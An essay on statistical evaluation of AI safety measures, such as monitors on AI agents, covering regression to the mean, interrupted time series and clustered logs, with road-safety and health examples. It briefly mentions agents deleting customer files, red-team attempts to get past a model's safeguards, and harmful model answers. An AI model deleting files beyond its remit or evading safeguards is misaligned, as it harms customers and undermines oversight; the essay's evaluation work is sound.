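OpenAI's evaluation is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's responses came closer to what the company and its clinicians wanted, but it doesn't show whether users were better off. Someone may ignore a good response, or call the hotline it recommends and find it busy. To find out whether users benefited, an evaluator needs outcomes that are recorded whether or not the safety measure is in place. Benning and colleagues had one such outcome, the amount of soap and hand rub that hospitals used. An AI company could count customers' requests to restore files that an agent deleted, since customers will make these requests with or without a monitor.

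Crisis services are one possible source of data on chatbots. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that people have contacted Crisis Text Line after learning of it from a chatbot. A rise in such contacts after an update could mean that the chatbot refers more people or that more of its users are in crisis. The service would have to record how people found it and, if possible, whether the conversation helped.

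Lawsuits are also an independent record of alleged harm, but they are filed late. Digital Trends counts at least 13 suits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. In February 2026, four months after the update, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file a number of new cases. Many of these probably concern conversations from before the update, so counting suits by filing date could make the update look harmful.

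Public incident records can't fill this gap, because their contents depend too heavily on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects published failures of AI agents, and its largest block of entries comes from a single research site.

A more direct approach would be to survey a random sample of users a few weeks after a sensitive conversation, using the same questions in the periods before and after an update. The users harmed most would be the least likely to answer, so the evaluator would also need to compare response rates between the two periods.

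## Would incidents have fallen anyway after a bad spell?

When a company introduces a safety measure after a bad month, incidents can fall even if detection stays the same and nothing else changes. A month's count depends partly on the system's underlying incident rate and partly on luck, such as how many awkward requests arrived. An unusually high count probably includes some bad luck that is unlikely to repeat, so the next count tends to be lower, an effect called regression to the mean.

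The idea of regression to the mean comes from Francis Galton, who found that tall parents had children shorter than themselves on average, while short parents had taller ones (*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*). *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm score, who will, on average, get a less extreme score in the final without having become less able.

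Safety measures are especially prone to this problem because people seldom adopt them after a quiet month. Anthropic, for example, tightened its safeguards in August 2026 after finding incidents in July. Some health programmes have the same problem because they enrol the patients who used the most care in the past year. *Implementation Science Workshop* warns that these patients will probably use less care the following year even without the programme.

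### How a useless monitor can cut incidents by 38%

Suppose 120 companies each run an agent that causes an average of 10 incidents a month. If incidents occur independently and at a constant average rate, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution. About three quarters of months have between 7 and 13 incidents, but one in 12 has 15 or more. In March, about ten of the companies have 15 or more incidents, with an average of 16.2.

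These ten companies buy a monitor that has no effect. In April they average 10 incidents again, 38% fewer than in March. The average for the other 110 companies also returns to 10, up from 9.4 in March, but no case study reports that rise.

A single company can make the same mistake by waiting for a bad month before it acts. Over a year, an agent with a constant underlying rate of 10 incidents a month has a 65% chance of at least one month with 15 or more. Campbell (1969) points out in *Reforms as Experiments* that in any series that fluctuates, the value after the "highest so far" will be lower on average. He ironically advises administrators to "pick the very worst year" if they need a good result whether or not it is valid.

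The effect is even stronger for rare incidents. Suppose a company has one serious incident every two years on average, and introduces a safety measure after a year with at least one. Even if the measure does nothing, there is a 61% chance that the next year has no serious incidents.

### When some companies really are riskier

In practice some agents are more dangerous than others, so a high count is partly bad luck and partly a sign of a high underlying rate. The best forecast for the next month therefore lies somewhere between the company's own count and the average for similar companies. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, the forecast is

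forecast = w × group mean + (1 − w) × company's count

w = group mean / (group mean + variance of the true rates)

Suppose the true monthly rates have a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. Then w, the weight on the mean, is 10/15, or two thirds, and a company with 16 incidents should expect 12 the next month, a 25% fall without any safety measure. A company with 4 incidents should expect a rise to 8.

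If the company with 16 incidents installs a monitor and then has 9, its count has fallen by 44% but is only 25% below the forecast of 12. Even that smaller gap could easily be luck, because the standard deviation of the next month's count is about 4.

Road safety researchers call this the empirical Bayes method. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues explain in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* that it corrects for regression to the mean and gives more precise estimates than two or three years of a site's accident history alone.

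The method needs the mean and variance of the true rates in a "reference population" of similar sites. *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"* lists three difficulties with this: the population has to be very large, choosing it is partly arbitrary, and its members usually don't match the site in question.

All three apply to AI companies, and the forecast depends heavily on the variance of the true rates. In the example, the forecast after 16 incidents would be 10 if that variance were 0, and 14 if it were 20. Nobody can observe the true rates, so the evaluator has to estimate their variance from recorded counts. The counts in the example would have a variance of about 15, with 10 due to chance and 5 due to real differences between companies. With counts from only ten companies, the standard error of that 15 would be about 7, so the evaluator could easily conclude that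 the companies don't differ at all, or that they differ far more than they do.

### The Connecticut crackdown on speeding

In 1955, 324 people died on the roads in Connecticut, a record for the decade. Two days before Christmas, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days on the first offence. He also threatened not to reappoint lenient judges. In the first half of 1956, the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, compared with 231 in the same months of 1955. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff said this 12.3% reduction showed the programme was "definitely worthwhile".

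Connecticut's traffic deaths fell in 1956 after a crackdown on speeding, but the fall looks much less impressive alongside the figures for 1951 to 1959 in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968). It was less than half the size of the previous year's rise, and only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958. The record toll of 1955 had probably prompted the crackdown, so some fall was likely anyway. The result also depended on the date of the comparison. By the end of June 1956 there had been 22 fewer deaths than a year earlier, but by the start of September the totals were almost equal, at 194 and 195.

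Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with four nearby states. Death rates fell in all of them in 1956, and Rhode Island, which had also had a sharp rise in 1955, improved more than Connecticut. But over the next three years Rhode Island's rate rose steadily while Connecticut's kept falling. Regression to the mean can explain a fall straight after a peak, but it can't plausibly explain a gap that keeps growing for three more years.

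In 1968 Campbell and Ross concluded that there was no unequivocal proof that the crackdown had reduced deaths. A year later Campbell was willing to say that the crackdown had some effect beyond regression to the mean. It may well have worked, as Ribicoff claimed, but the fall in deaths from 324 to 284 was poor evidence that it did.

### How much of the fall did speed cameras cause?

British authorities often put speed cameras where there had recently been a lot of accidents, so regression to the mean was a serious problem in evaluating them. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. They estimated each site's expected number of accidents from its traffic flow, road type and number of junctions, and combined this with the site's own record using the empirical Bayes method. They also used national accident totals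 to allow for the general trend.

| Within 500 metres of the camera | Fatal and serious accidents | All injury accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | −34% | −26% |
| Regression to the mean | −18% | −5% |
| National trend | −5% | +4% |
| Effect of the cameras | −11% | −25% |
| 95% interval for the effect | −26% to +9% | −35% to −14% |

Regression to the mean accounted for more than half of the fall in fatal and serious accidents. The cameras accounted for about a third, and nearly half of the cameras' share came from drivers switching to other routes, where they could still have accidents. For all injury accidents together, regression to the mean made little difference.

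Luck affects small counts more, which probably explains much of the contrast. In the three years before the cameras, there were 15.9 injury accidents per kilometre, but only 2.7 of them were fatal or serious. Serious AI incidents are also rare, so luck has a larger effect on their counts too.

Regression to the mean can also make a good measure look harmful. Newspapers had named the "worst" cameras, where serious accidents had increased. Mountain and colleagues point out that some of these sites may, by chance, have had unusually few accidents before the camera was installed. Similarly, a company that tests a monitor on the agent with the fewest past incidents could see incidents rise even if the monitor works.

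Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, thinks that Mountain and colleagues overestimated regression to the mean and therefore underestimated the cameras' effect. Their reference population was ordinary main roads in six counties. But local engineers and police had chosen camera sites partly for a history of speed-related collisions, so these sites were probably more dangerous than ordinary roads with the same traffic. Allsop quotes an analyst who would gladly allow for regression if given an appropriate mean.

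Allsop still found signs of substantial regression to the mean in data that didn't require a reference population. Four areas had figures for the three years before the usual baseline period. Serious cases at their camera sites rose from 757 in those earlier years to 910 in the baseline period, although the national trend implied a fall to about 681. The baseline was therefore about a third too high. The four areas weren't a representative sample, but the check is simple, and an AI company with old enough records could do the same.

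The size of the correction varies widely. York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes three estimates by a Newcastle University team for mobile cameras:

| Sites | Fall in casualties | Fall credited to the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Northumbria, 56 sites | 32% | 7% |
| North Yorkshire, 22 sites | 28% | 20% |
| North Yorkshire, later study of 49 sites | 38% | 36% |

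In the later study, casualties fell by 130, from 339 to 209, and the team attributed about 120 of that fall to the cameras. Police had chosen some of the sites because of community concern rather than casualties, which may be one reason regression to the mean was so small. Evaluators have no standard percentage to subtract for it.

Speed cameras do seem to work. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017) describes a study that compared 771 English camera sites with 4,787 other points on the roads and found that cameras reduced collisions by an average of 30%.

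### A bad spell with a real cause

Incidents can also return to normal because a specific problem went away. Suppose a faulty software release raises an agent's incidents from 10 a month to 20 in March, and developers fix it in April. Incidents would halve even without a monitor, but the fix is a concurrent change, not regression to the mean.

The distinction between regression and the effect of a single unusual fault isn't always sharp. *Scientific Misunderstanding* objects that saying something changed "because of regression" doesn't identify a cause, and every incident in an unlucky month did have its own causes. The practical difference is that regression results from many small influences that vary all the time, so its size can be roughly estimated from a system's past variation. That variation is little help in estimating the effect of a single unusual fault.

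The empirical Bayes formula can therefore mislead. After a month with 20 incidents, it predicts about 13 for the next month, but the true expectation is 10 if developers have fixed the fault and 20 if they haven't. If the fault remains and a good monitor reduces incidents from 20 to 13, an evaluator using the formula would conclude that the monitor had no effect.

Evaluators should examine the incidents before attributing a bad month to luck. If most of the extra incidents involve one release, customer or tool, there is probably a specific cause. The count may also be too high to be plausibly due to luck. At a constant rate of 10 incidents a month, chance alone would produce a month with 20 or more only about once in 24 years.

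The rise in Connecticut may have been partly real. Deaths also increased in three of the four nearby states in 1955, which suggests a shared cause such as weather or traffic. Campbell adds that public alarm about the 1955 toll may have made people drive more carefully, which he regards as a rival cause separate from regression.

### Choosing a fairer baseline

The simplest remedy is to leave the bad spell out of the baseline. If a company introduces a safety measure because of its March figures, it can compare the months after the measure began with the months up to February.

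*The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain* (Owen, Ursachi and Allsop, 2016) leaves out the period that led to a site's selection when estimating the effect of cameras that measure a vehicle's speed over a stretch of road. At 25 sites, fatal and serious collisions were 24.9% more frequent in that period than in the other months before the cameras. A simple comparison of three years before and after showed a 50% fall, from 146 collisions to 73. Excluding the selection period and adjusting for the trend on similar roads reduced the estimated fall to 36%. The two results cover different sets of roads, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the bias. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that the UK transport department's head of statistics called the basic approach "straightforward and logical".

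Leaving the bad spell out of the baseline creates a much smaller error in the opposite direction. If a company acts the first time a month reaches 15 incidents, all its earlier months had 14 or fewer. If the true rate is 10 a month, those earlier months average 9.4, so a useless monitor appears to increase incidents by 6%.

Another remedy is to keep the bad month but use a longer baseline. In the same example, a three-month baseline that ends with the bad month averages 11.7, which produces a false fall of 15%. A twelve-month baseline averages 10.0, and the false fall disappears.

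A long baseline doesn't help if the company used all of it to decide whether to act. Many British camera sites had baselines of three years, but the authorities had chosen the sites using much of the same data. For AI systems, a long baseline may also cover periods with an older model or different users. A trend model can account for some of these changes, but not all.

A company can also use its own history to estimate how much regression to expect. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends looking at periods without an intervention. If the company did nothing after four earlier bad months, the months that followed them give a rough idea of what would have happened this time without the safety measure.

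The best protection is to choose the start date without looking at incident counts, for example by tying it to a scheduled software release. Campbell advised administrators who faced a momentary extreme to delay their programme by a year or two. Such a delay would be hard to defend after a serious AI incident, but the company can act immediately and leave the bad spell out of its baseline. It can keep fixed dates for less urgent measures.

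Regression to the mean can also affect test results. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, purely at random. Developers collect the 100 prompts it failed and give them to a new model that is no better. The new model fails about 10, which looks like a 90% improvement. Unlike road engineers, AI developers can correct for this by running the old model on the same 100 prompts again, where it will also fail about 10.

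### When regression isn't a problem

Campbell and Ross contrast the crackdown, which a governor may order because deaths were high, with a tornado, whose timing doesn't depend on earlier death tolls. Similarly, if a company installs a monitor because a new law takes effect or a rival had an incident, its own incident count beforehand was no more likely than usual to be high, although news of the rival's incident may have made its staff more careful.

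Regression also largely cancels out if an evaluator counts incidents everywhere, not only where the company introduced the measure. Allsop describes an evaluation in West London that covered collisions on the whole affected road network, so rises at lucky sites balanced falls at unlucky ones. A company that puts a monitor on its five worst agents could likewise count incidents across all its agents. The monitor's effect would be harder to detect in the larger total, and the wider count wouldn't help if the company had acted because the total itself was unusually high.

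Chance has little effect on very large counts if the incidents are independent. If a system averages 10,000 minor incidents a month, chance typically changes the total by only about 1%. But AI incidents often aren't independent, since one bug or one persistent attacker can cause hundreds. A company should therefore check how much its monthly counts have varied before assuming that regression to the mean is negligible.

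## What does a longer record add to a single before and after?

A company that has monthly figures from before it introduced a safety measure can check whether incidents were already falling. An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after the introduction, and projects the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the measure. The method still has to assume that the earlier trend would have continued, but this is usually more plausible than assuming that nothing would have changed, as a comparison of two averages does.

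The method is common in public health because governments often introduce a policy everywhere at once. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates it on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. The data cover 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events in each month. After the ban, admissions were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier pattern.

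### The regression equation

Researchers usually estimate the trends with segmented regression, which fits one line before the measure and another after it:

Y_t = β0 + β1·T + β2·X_t + β3·(T − T0)·X_t + ε_t

- Y_t is the outcome in month t, here incidents per million agent runs.
- T is the number of the month, and T0 is the month in which the measure began.
- X_t is 0 before the measure and 1 from T0 onwards.
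- β0 is the level at which the first line starts.
- β1 is the earlier trend, the change per month before the measure.
- β2 is the change of level, an immediate jump or drop at T0.
- β3 is the change of trend, the difference between the later slope and the earlier one.
- ε_t is the variation that the lines don't explain.

The first two terms, continued past T0, give the counterfactual. The estimated effect in any later month is therefore β2 + β3·(T − T0).

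Suppose an agent does a million runs every month and a monitor goes live at the start of month 13. With a year of data on each side, the company estimates β0 = 62, β1 = −2, β2 = −6 and β3 = 0.5. Before the monitor, the rate fell from 60 in month 1 to 38 in month 12. The projection for month 13 is 36, but the second line starts at 30, so the monitor seems to have prevented six incidents that month. After that the rate falls by only 1.5 a month. By month 24 it is 13.5, compared with a projection of 14, so the monitor's benefit has almost worn off.

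Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, reduce the two effects to one figure by taking the gap between the lines halfway through the later period. Here that gap is 3.25 incidents a month. A simple before-and-after study would have reported a fall from 49 to about 22 and attributed the whole drop of about 27 to the monitor.

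The 2016 tutorial misprinted the last term of the equation as β3·T·X_t, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini corrected it in a corrigendum (2020). The misprinted version fits the same two lines, but its β2 is the gap between them at month 0, long before the monitor existed. In the example, β2 would be −12.5, and a reader who took it for the immediate drop would think the monitor's initial effect was twice its actual size.

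### When incidents were already falling

Suppose instead that the monitor does nothing and the rate keeps falling by 2 a month. Incidents average 49 in the first year and 25 in the second, so the company can truthfully report that they fell by about half after it installed the monitor, but the regression gives β2 = 0 and β3 = 0.

The same two averages are compatible with very different effects, depending on the earlier trend:

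| Earlier trend per month | Projected average for the second year | Actual average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 61 | 25 | −36 |
| 0 | 49 | 25 | −24 |
| −1 | 37 | 25 | −12 |
| −2 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| −2.5 | 19 | 25 | +6 |

Wilder and Zhou illustrate the last row with an invented deployment in which outcomes improve after launch, but by less than the earlier trend implied. The time series therefore shows harm, even though a simple before-and-after comparison shows a benefit.

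The shape of the projected trend matters too. A straight line that falls by 2 a month reaches zero in month 31, which is implausible for most kinds of incident. Evaluators who work with counts therefore often use Poisson regression, which projects a constant percentage change. Fitted to the same first year, it gives a fall of about 4% a month and a projected average of 30 for the second year, instead of the straight line's 25. Compared with that projection, the useless monitor appears to have cut incidents by about a sixth.

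Both models fit the first year well, so the data can't show which is right. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise evaluators to decide in advance what kind of effect they expect, such as an immediate drop, a gradual change or a change after a delay. An evaluator who tries several kinds of effect, or several trends, and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

### How many months are enough?

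Projecting a trend costs a lot of precision, because a small error in the slope grows with every month of projection. The table shows the margin of error in the straight-line example if the counts vary only by chance:

| Months before | Months after | Projected average | 95% margin for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 34 | ±28 |
| 6 | 6 | 31 | ±19 |
| 12 | 12 | 25 | ±14 |
| 24 | 12 | 25 | ±9 |

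With a year of data on each side, even a monitor that halved incidents, lowering the average by 12.5, would probably go undetected. Simply comparing the two yearly averages gives a margin of only about 5, but that margin is valid only if incidents were not already rising or falling before the monitor was introduced.

Researchers disagree about the minimum number of time points. *Taxation of the fat content of foods for reducing their consumption*, a review of food taxes, accepted studies with three before and three after. Fretheim and colleagues think that fewer than six is probably too few. Lopez Bernal and colleagues set no fixed number, because the number needed also depends on how much the data vary and how large the effect is. Splitting monthly data into weeks adds points but hardly any information, because the incidents are the same.

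A longer history helps only while the old trend still applies. Few AI products go two years without a new model, so most companies probably can't collect the record described in the last row of the table.

The margins also hold only if the months are independent. Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, which is called autocorrelation, because a bug or an attacker can affect several months in a row. Ordinary regression then gives an interval that is too narrow. If the correlation between one month and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further month, 24 months give about as much information on the average level as eight independent ones. Fretheim and colleagues tested each of their series for autocorrelation and adjusted the regression where they found it.

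Seasonal changes can also be mistaken for the effect of a safety measure. A coding agent may have fewer incidents in August and December because its users are on holiday, and a monitor introduced in July would appear to have caused the drop. The usual remedy is to add a term for each calendar month to the regression, but this fails when there is exactly one year of data on each side of the monitor's introduction. Each calendar month then appears once without the monitor and once, a year later, with it, so the regression can't separate the monitor's immediate effect from twelve months of ordinary trend. The company needs a longer record or a simpler seasonal curve.

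In the Italian data, adjusting for the season and for more variation than a Poisson model allows barely changed the estimated fall in admissions, but it widened the interval from 7–14% to 5–16%. The interval still excluded zero because the data had hundreds of events a month, far more than most records of serious AI incidents.

### Seventeen events in the history of self-driving cars

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, looked for the effects of 17 events on incidents with autonomous vehicles. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average for the six months before with the average for the six months after. These are simple before-and-after comparisons because they don't project the earlier trend past the event.

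None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is necessary because 17 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Abraham and colleagues consider the lack of significant changes informative, although their data could hardly have produced a significant result whatever had happened. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that companies react so fast to a crash that the following six months contain both the shock and the response. Uber, for example, suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018.

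The AI Incident Database had only 75 incidents over 128 months, and 57% of the months had none. A six-month period therefore had three or four incidents on average. If an event had stopped all incidents, the count would typically have fallen from four to zero, and a change at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight. After the correction, a single event would stand out only if there were at least ten incidents before it and none after.

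The directions of the changes also look much like noise. Of the eight events that should have reduced incidents, three were followed by a fall and four by a rise. Of the nine that should have increased them, four were followed by a fall and three by a rise. The fatal Uber crash and the suspension of Uber's tests count as separate events, but both happened in March 2018, so they have the same six months on either side and the same result. No analysis of monthly data could separate their effects.

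Late reports made the record even less reliable. The average delay was 170 days, almost as long as the six-month window. The fitted delay model implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the average. Dating incidents by when they occurred places them correctly before or after an event, but it leaves the latest months undercounted, which tilts the second line of a segmented regression downwards.

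Abraham and colleagues scaled up the counts for the latest months to allow for reports still to come. In a second case study, on deepfakes, they multiplied the most recent month's count by up to five. Most of a count scaled up that much is an estimate, so an evaluator with enough data would do better to leave those months out.

The clearest sign that the 17 comparisons missed a real change comes from the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023. Incidents in the database rose slightly over the next six months because press coverage surged. But California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision, and Cruise's reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Cruise's cars had stopped driving, so the drop doesn't show that they became safer per mile, but it does show that a sparse record based on press coverage can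 fail to reflect a large change.

Even four years of mileage data weren't enough to establish a trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles driven in California. The rate fell by an estimated 0.023 a month, which would total 1.1 over the whole period, about two thirds of the average. But the estimate was also compatible with no trend (p = 0.27), so an evaluator couldn't reliably project the rate forward.

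### Changes that begin on the same day

After TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020, Abraham and colleagues found that their measure of deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after correction). They concluded that rules on a single platform can work. But when they divided the same series into periods, a stretch of unusually low risk began in July 2020, a month before the policy. They labelled that period "COVID-era suppression".

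The average number of recorded deepfake incidents rose from 0.2 a month in the period up to June 2020 to 0.3 a month between July 2020 and February 2022. But the measure of risk fell because it adjusts for the availability of deepfake software and for public attention. The policy may have helped, but this result is weak evidence that it did.

A longer record keeps a steady trend from being mistaken for an effect of the safety measure, because the projection includes the trend. But it can't separate the measure's effect from that of anything else that starts at T0. If a new model is released or detection improves that month, β2 includes those effects too, and more months of data would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise.

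*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* warns that such coincidences are common after highly publicised incidents, and Anthropic's changes in August 2026 illustrate this. Careful statistics don't remove the problem. *Implementation of an ai-enabled multimodal emergency care system* evaluates an AI system for cardiac emergencies in Anyang, China. The study had no control region because all three counties got the system at once, for reasons of equity. The researchers tested for autocorrelation and seasonal patterns, then repeated the analysis with a three-month delay, without the first month, and with an adjustment for the number of emergency calls. These are sensible checks on the model, but if the counties had also retrained their ambulance crews that month, none of the checks would have separated the effect of the retraining from that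 of the AI system.

A longer record can either reduce or worsen the error from regression to the mean. It can reveal that the period just before a measure was abnormal, as it did for Connecticut's traffic deaths. But segmented regression can also exaggerate the error. Suppose an agent has 10 incidents a month for eleven months and 16 in the twelfth, after which the company installs a useless monitor and incidents return to 10. Because the bad month comes last, it tilts the line fitted to the months before the monitor upwards. The projected average for the following year is then 13.3, and the monitor seems to have cut incidents by 25%. A plain average of the twelve months is 10.5, which makes the false fall only 5%. If the company leaves the bad month out, the projection is 10.

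### Comparisons with randomised trials

Researchers can test interrupted time series analysis by applying it to a randomised trial's data without the control group, then comparing the result with the trial's. Fretheim (2025), in *Evaluating health system interventions*, recalls doing this with a Norwegian trial that encouraged doctors to prescribe a recommended drug for high blood pressure. The time series gave an effect of 12%, which was within the 95% interval around the trial's estimate of 9%. A summary by the Commonwealth Fund called the method "equally valid", but added that this was a single case.

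Fretheim and colleagues then looked for more trials and found 89 that seemed usable. They obtained the data for 19 and could analyse eight, including the Norwegian one. These trials gave nine comparisons, and the intervals from the different methods overlapped in eight of the nine.

Overlapping intervals are a lenient test of agreement. One trial tested special units for patients with chest pain in British hospitals. The trial analysis showed a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the share of patients admitted (interval −2.7 to 5.8), while the time series showed a fall of 5.2 points (−9.0 to −1.3). The intervals overlap, but a hospital manager would draw opposite conclusions from the two results. The time series may be closer to the truth, because admissions had been rising in one group and falling in the other before the units opened, and the trial analysis ignored those trends. When Fretheim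 and colleagues analysed the difference between the two groups over time, they found a fall of 8.1 points.

The one clear failure had the longest record. In an English trial, family doctors received brief educational messages with their diabetic patients' test results. The share of patients who met a blood sugar target had been falling for 24 time points, and it stopped falling when the messages began. An evaluator with only this series would have credited the messages. But the decline stopped at the same time among patients whose doctors didn't get the messages, and Fretheim and colleagues never found out why. They warn that it may be impossible to predict when a control group will be needed.

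The method worked best where the effect was large and immediate. When an American medical centre began alerting doctors to problems missing from patients' records, the doctors immediately added far more of them. The time series and the trial gave very similar estimates of the effect. The series also showed the effect fading over the following months, which the standard trial analysis would have missed.

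*Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) reached a much less favourable result. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which created a large randomised experiment. Baicker and Svoronos found that a single time series would have shown a large, statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. They argue that the design is much more vulnerable to confounding than its users tend to admit.

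These tests are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and most had favourable conditions. Researchers usually choose a trial's start date for practical reasons, whereas AI companies often act because incidents have just peaked, and change several other things in the same weeks. A single series is therefore likely to mislead AI companies more often than it misled Fretheim and colleagues.

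## How far can a handful of deployments generalise?

Whether a tool would work elsewhere is a question of external validity, and the sample size for that question is the number of deployments, where a deployment is one system or organisation that uses the tool. A million logs from one company count as one deployment because they all cover the same models, staff and kinds of customer. Governor's 347 task records also count as one deployment.

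A company that only wants to know whether its own agents became safer can use logs as the unit of analysis and learn a lot from a million of them. But those logs contain no information about how much results differ between organisations, so it would be a mistake to count them as a million pieces of evidence about other companies.

Medical researchers call this mistake a unit-of-analysis error. *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) describes trials that assign whole schools or clinics to a treatment but analyse the results as if they had assigned each person separately. The confidence intervals are then too narrow, and useless treatments look effective too often.

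The same error is easy to make when testing AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who makes 100 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, each adapted to the last, has run one trial rather than 100. Kaur also discusses a test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2, an early model, 328 prompts and collected five answers to each. For four prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Users would care more about the share of all answers that were harmful, but nobody can calculate it because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

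### What 3,000 logs are worth

Statisticians measure how much information clustering costs with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of logs per deployment, and r is the correlation between logs from the same deployment. If r is 0, logs from the same deployment are no more alike than logs from different deployments, and if r is 1, they are identical. The effective sample size is the total number of logs divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent logs that would give the same amount of information about the average.

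Suppose three deployments supply 1,000 logs each, and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so the 3,000 logs carry the information of about 59 independent ones. Collecting a million logs from each deployment would raise that to only 60. Spreading the original 3,000 over more deployments would help far more:

| Correlation r | 3 deployments, 1,000 logs each | 3 deployments, 1 million logs each | 30 deployments, 100 logs each |
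|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 273 | 300 | 1,508 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 60 | 504 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 | 144 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Higgins and colleagues write that correlations within clusters are typically below 0.05 in medical trials, and that larger clusters tend to have smaller correlations. But small correlations still matter when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives the example of 1,000 observations per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, which makes the true standard error about 3.3 times the one calculated by treating the observations as independent. Logs from one AI deployment could easily be more alike than patients at one clinic, because they may all come from the same model with the same prompt.

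The design effect applies to an average level, such as the incident rate across deployments. In a before-and-after study, each deployment is its own baseline, so stable differences in level largely cancel out, and variation in the measure's effect across deployments matters instead. The simplest approach is to calculate a single percentage fall in incidents for each deployment and analyse those figures.

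Researchers can also keep the individual logs and use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related test questions. This works badly with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters. It estimates that with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate actually has a rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

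### Forecasting the fourth deployment

Suppose three companies install a monitor, and their incidents fall by 10%, 40% and 70%. The mean fall is 40%, the standard deviation is 30 percentage points, and the standard error of the mean is 30/√3, or 17.3. Three values give a poor estimate of the spread, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore 40 ± 74.5, or roughly from a 35% rise to a 115% fall.

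Incidents can't fall by more than 100%, so the upper limit is impossible. It appears because the formula assumes a bell curve. Using the logarithm of the ratio of later to earlier incidents avoids the problem, but the resulting interval, from an 86% fall to a 117% rise, is no more reassuring.

That interval is for the average effect across similar deployments. A fourth company wants to know what will happen to its own incidents, which requires a prediction interval. If k is the number of deployments and s their standard deviation, a simple version is

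mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

For the three companies this gives 40 ± 149, or −109% to 189%. The 1/k under the root reflects uncertainty about the average, and shrinks as deployments accumulate. The 1 reflects how far the new deployment may itself be from the average, and it never shrinks. The table assumes that the mean stays at 40% and the standard deviation at 30 points:

| Deployments | 95% interval for the average fall | 95% prediction interval for the next deployment |
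|---|---|---|
| 3 | −34% to 115% | −109% to 189% |
| 5 | 3% to 77% | −51% to 131% |
| 10 | 19% to 61% | −31% to 111% |
| 30 | 29% to 51% | −22% to 102% |

With 30 deployments, the average benefit is beyond reasonable doubt, yet the next customer could still see incidents rise. Some of the spread between companies will be chance variation in their own counts. A full meta-analysis would separate this out, as the formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* does, but that formula also uses a larger multiplier when there are few studies. If all of the spread were real, the formula would use the three companies' results to forecast −400% to 480% for a fourth, a range too wide to be of much use.

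*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the share of comparable studies expected to show a relevant benefit or harm. If the true reductions in incidents followed a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, incidents would rise in about 9% of deployments. A buyer may find that figure easier to use than a prediction interval. As *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* explains, predictions apply only to a new case that is sufficiently similar to the old ones, so a bank can't use either measure to predict its own results from deployments at three games studios.

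### Five improvements out of five

Vendors often report that every customer improved. If a useless tool left each customer equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of five improvements out of five would be 1 in 32. The chance that all five change in the same direction is twice that, so a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. Five improvements out of five are therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, but six out of six would be, with a p-value of 0.031.

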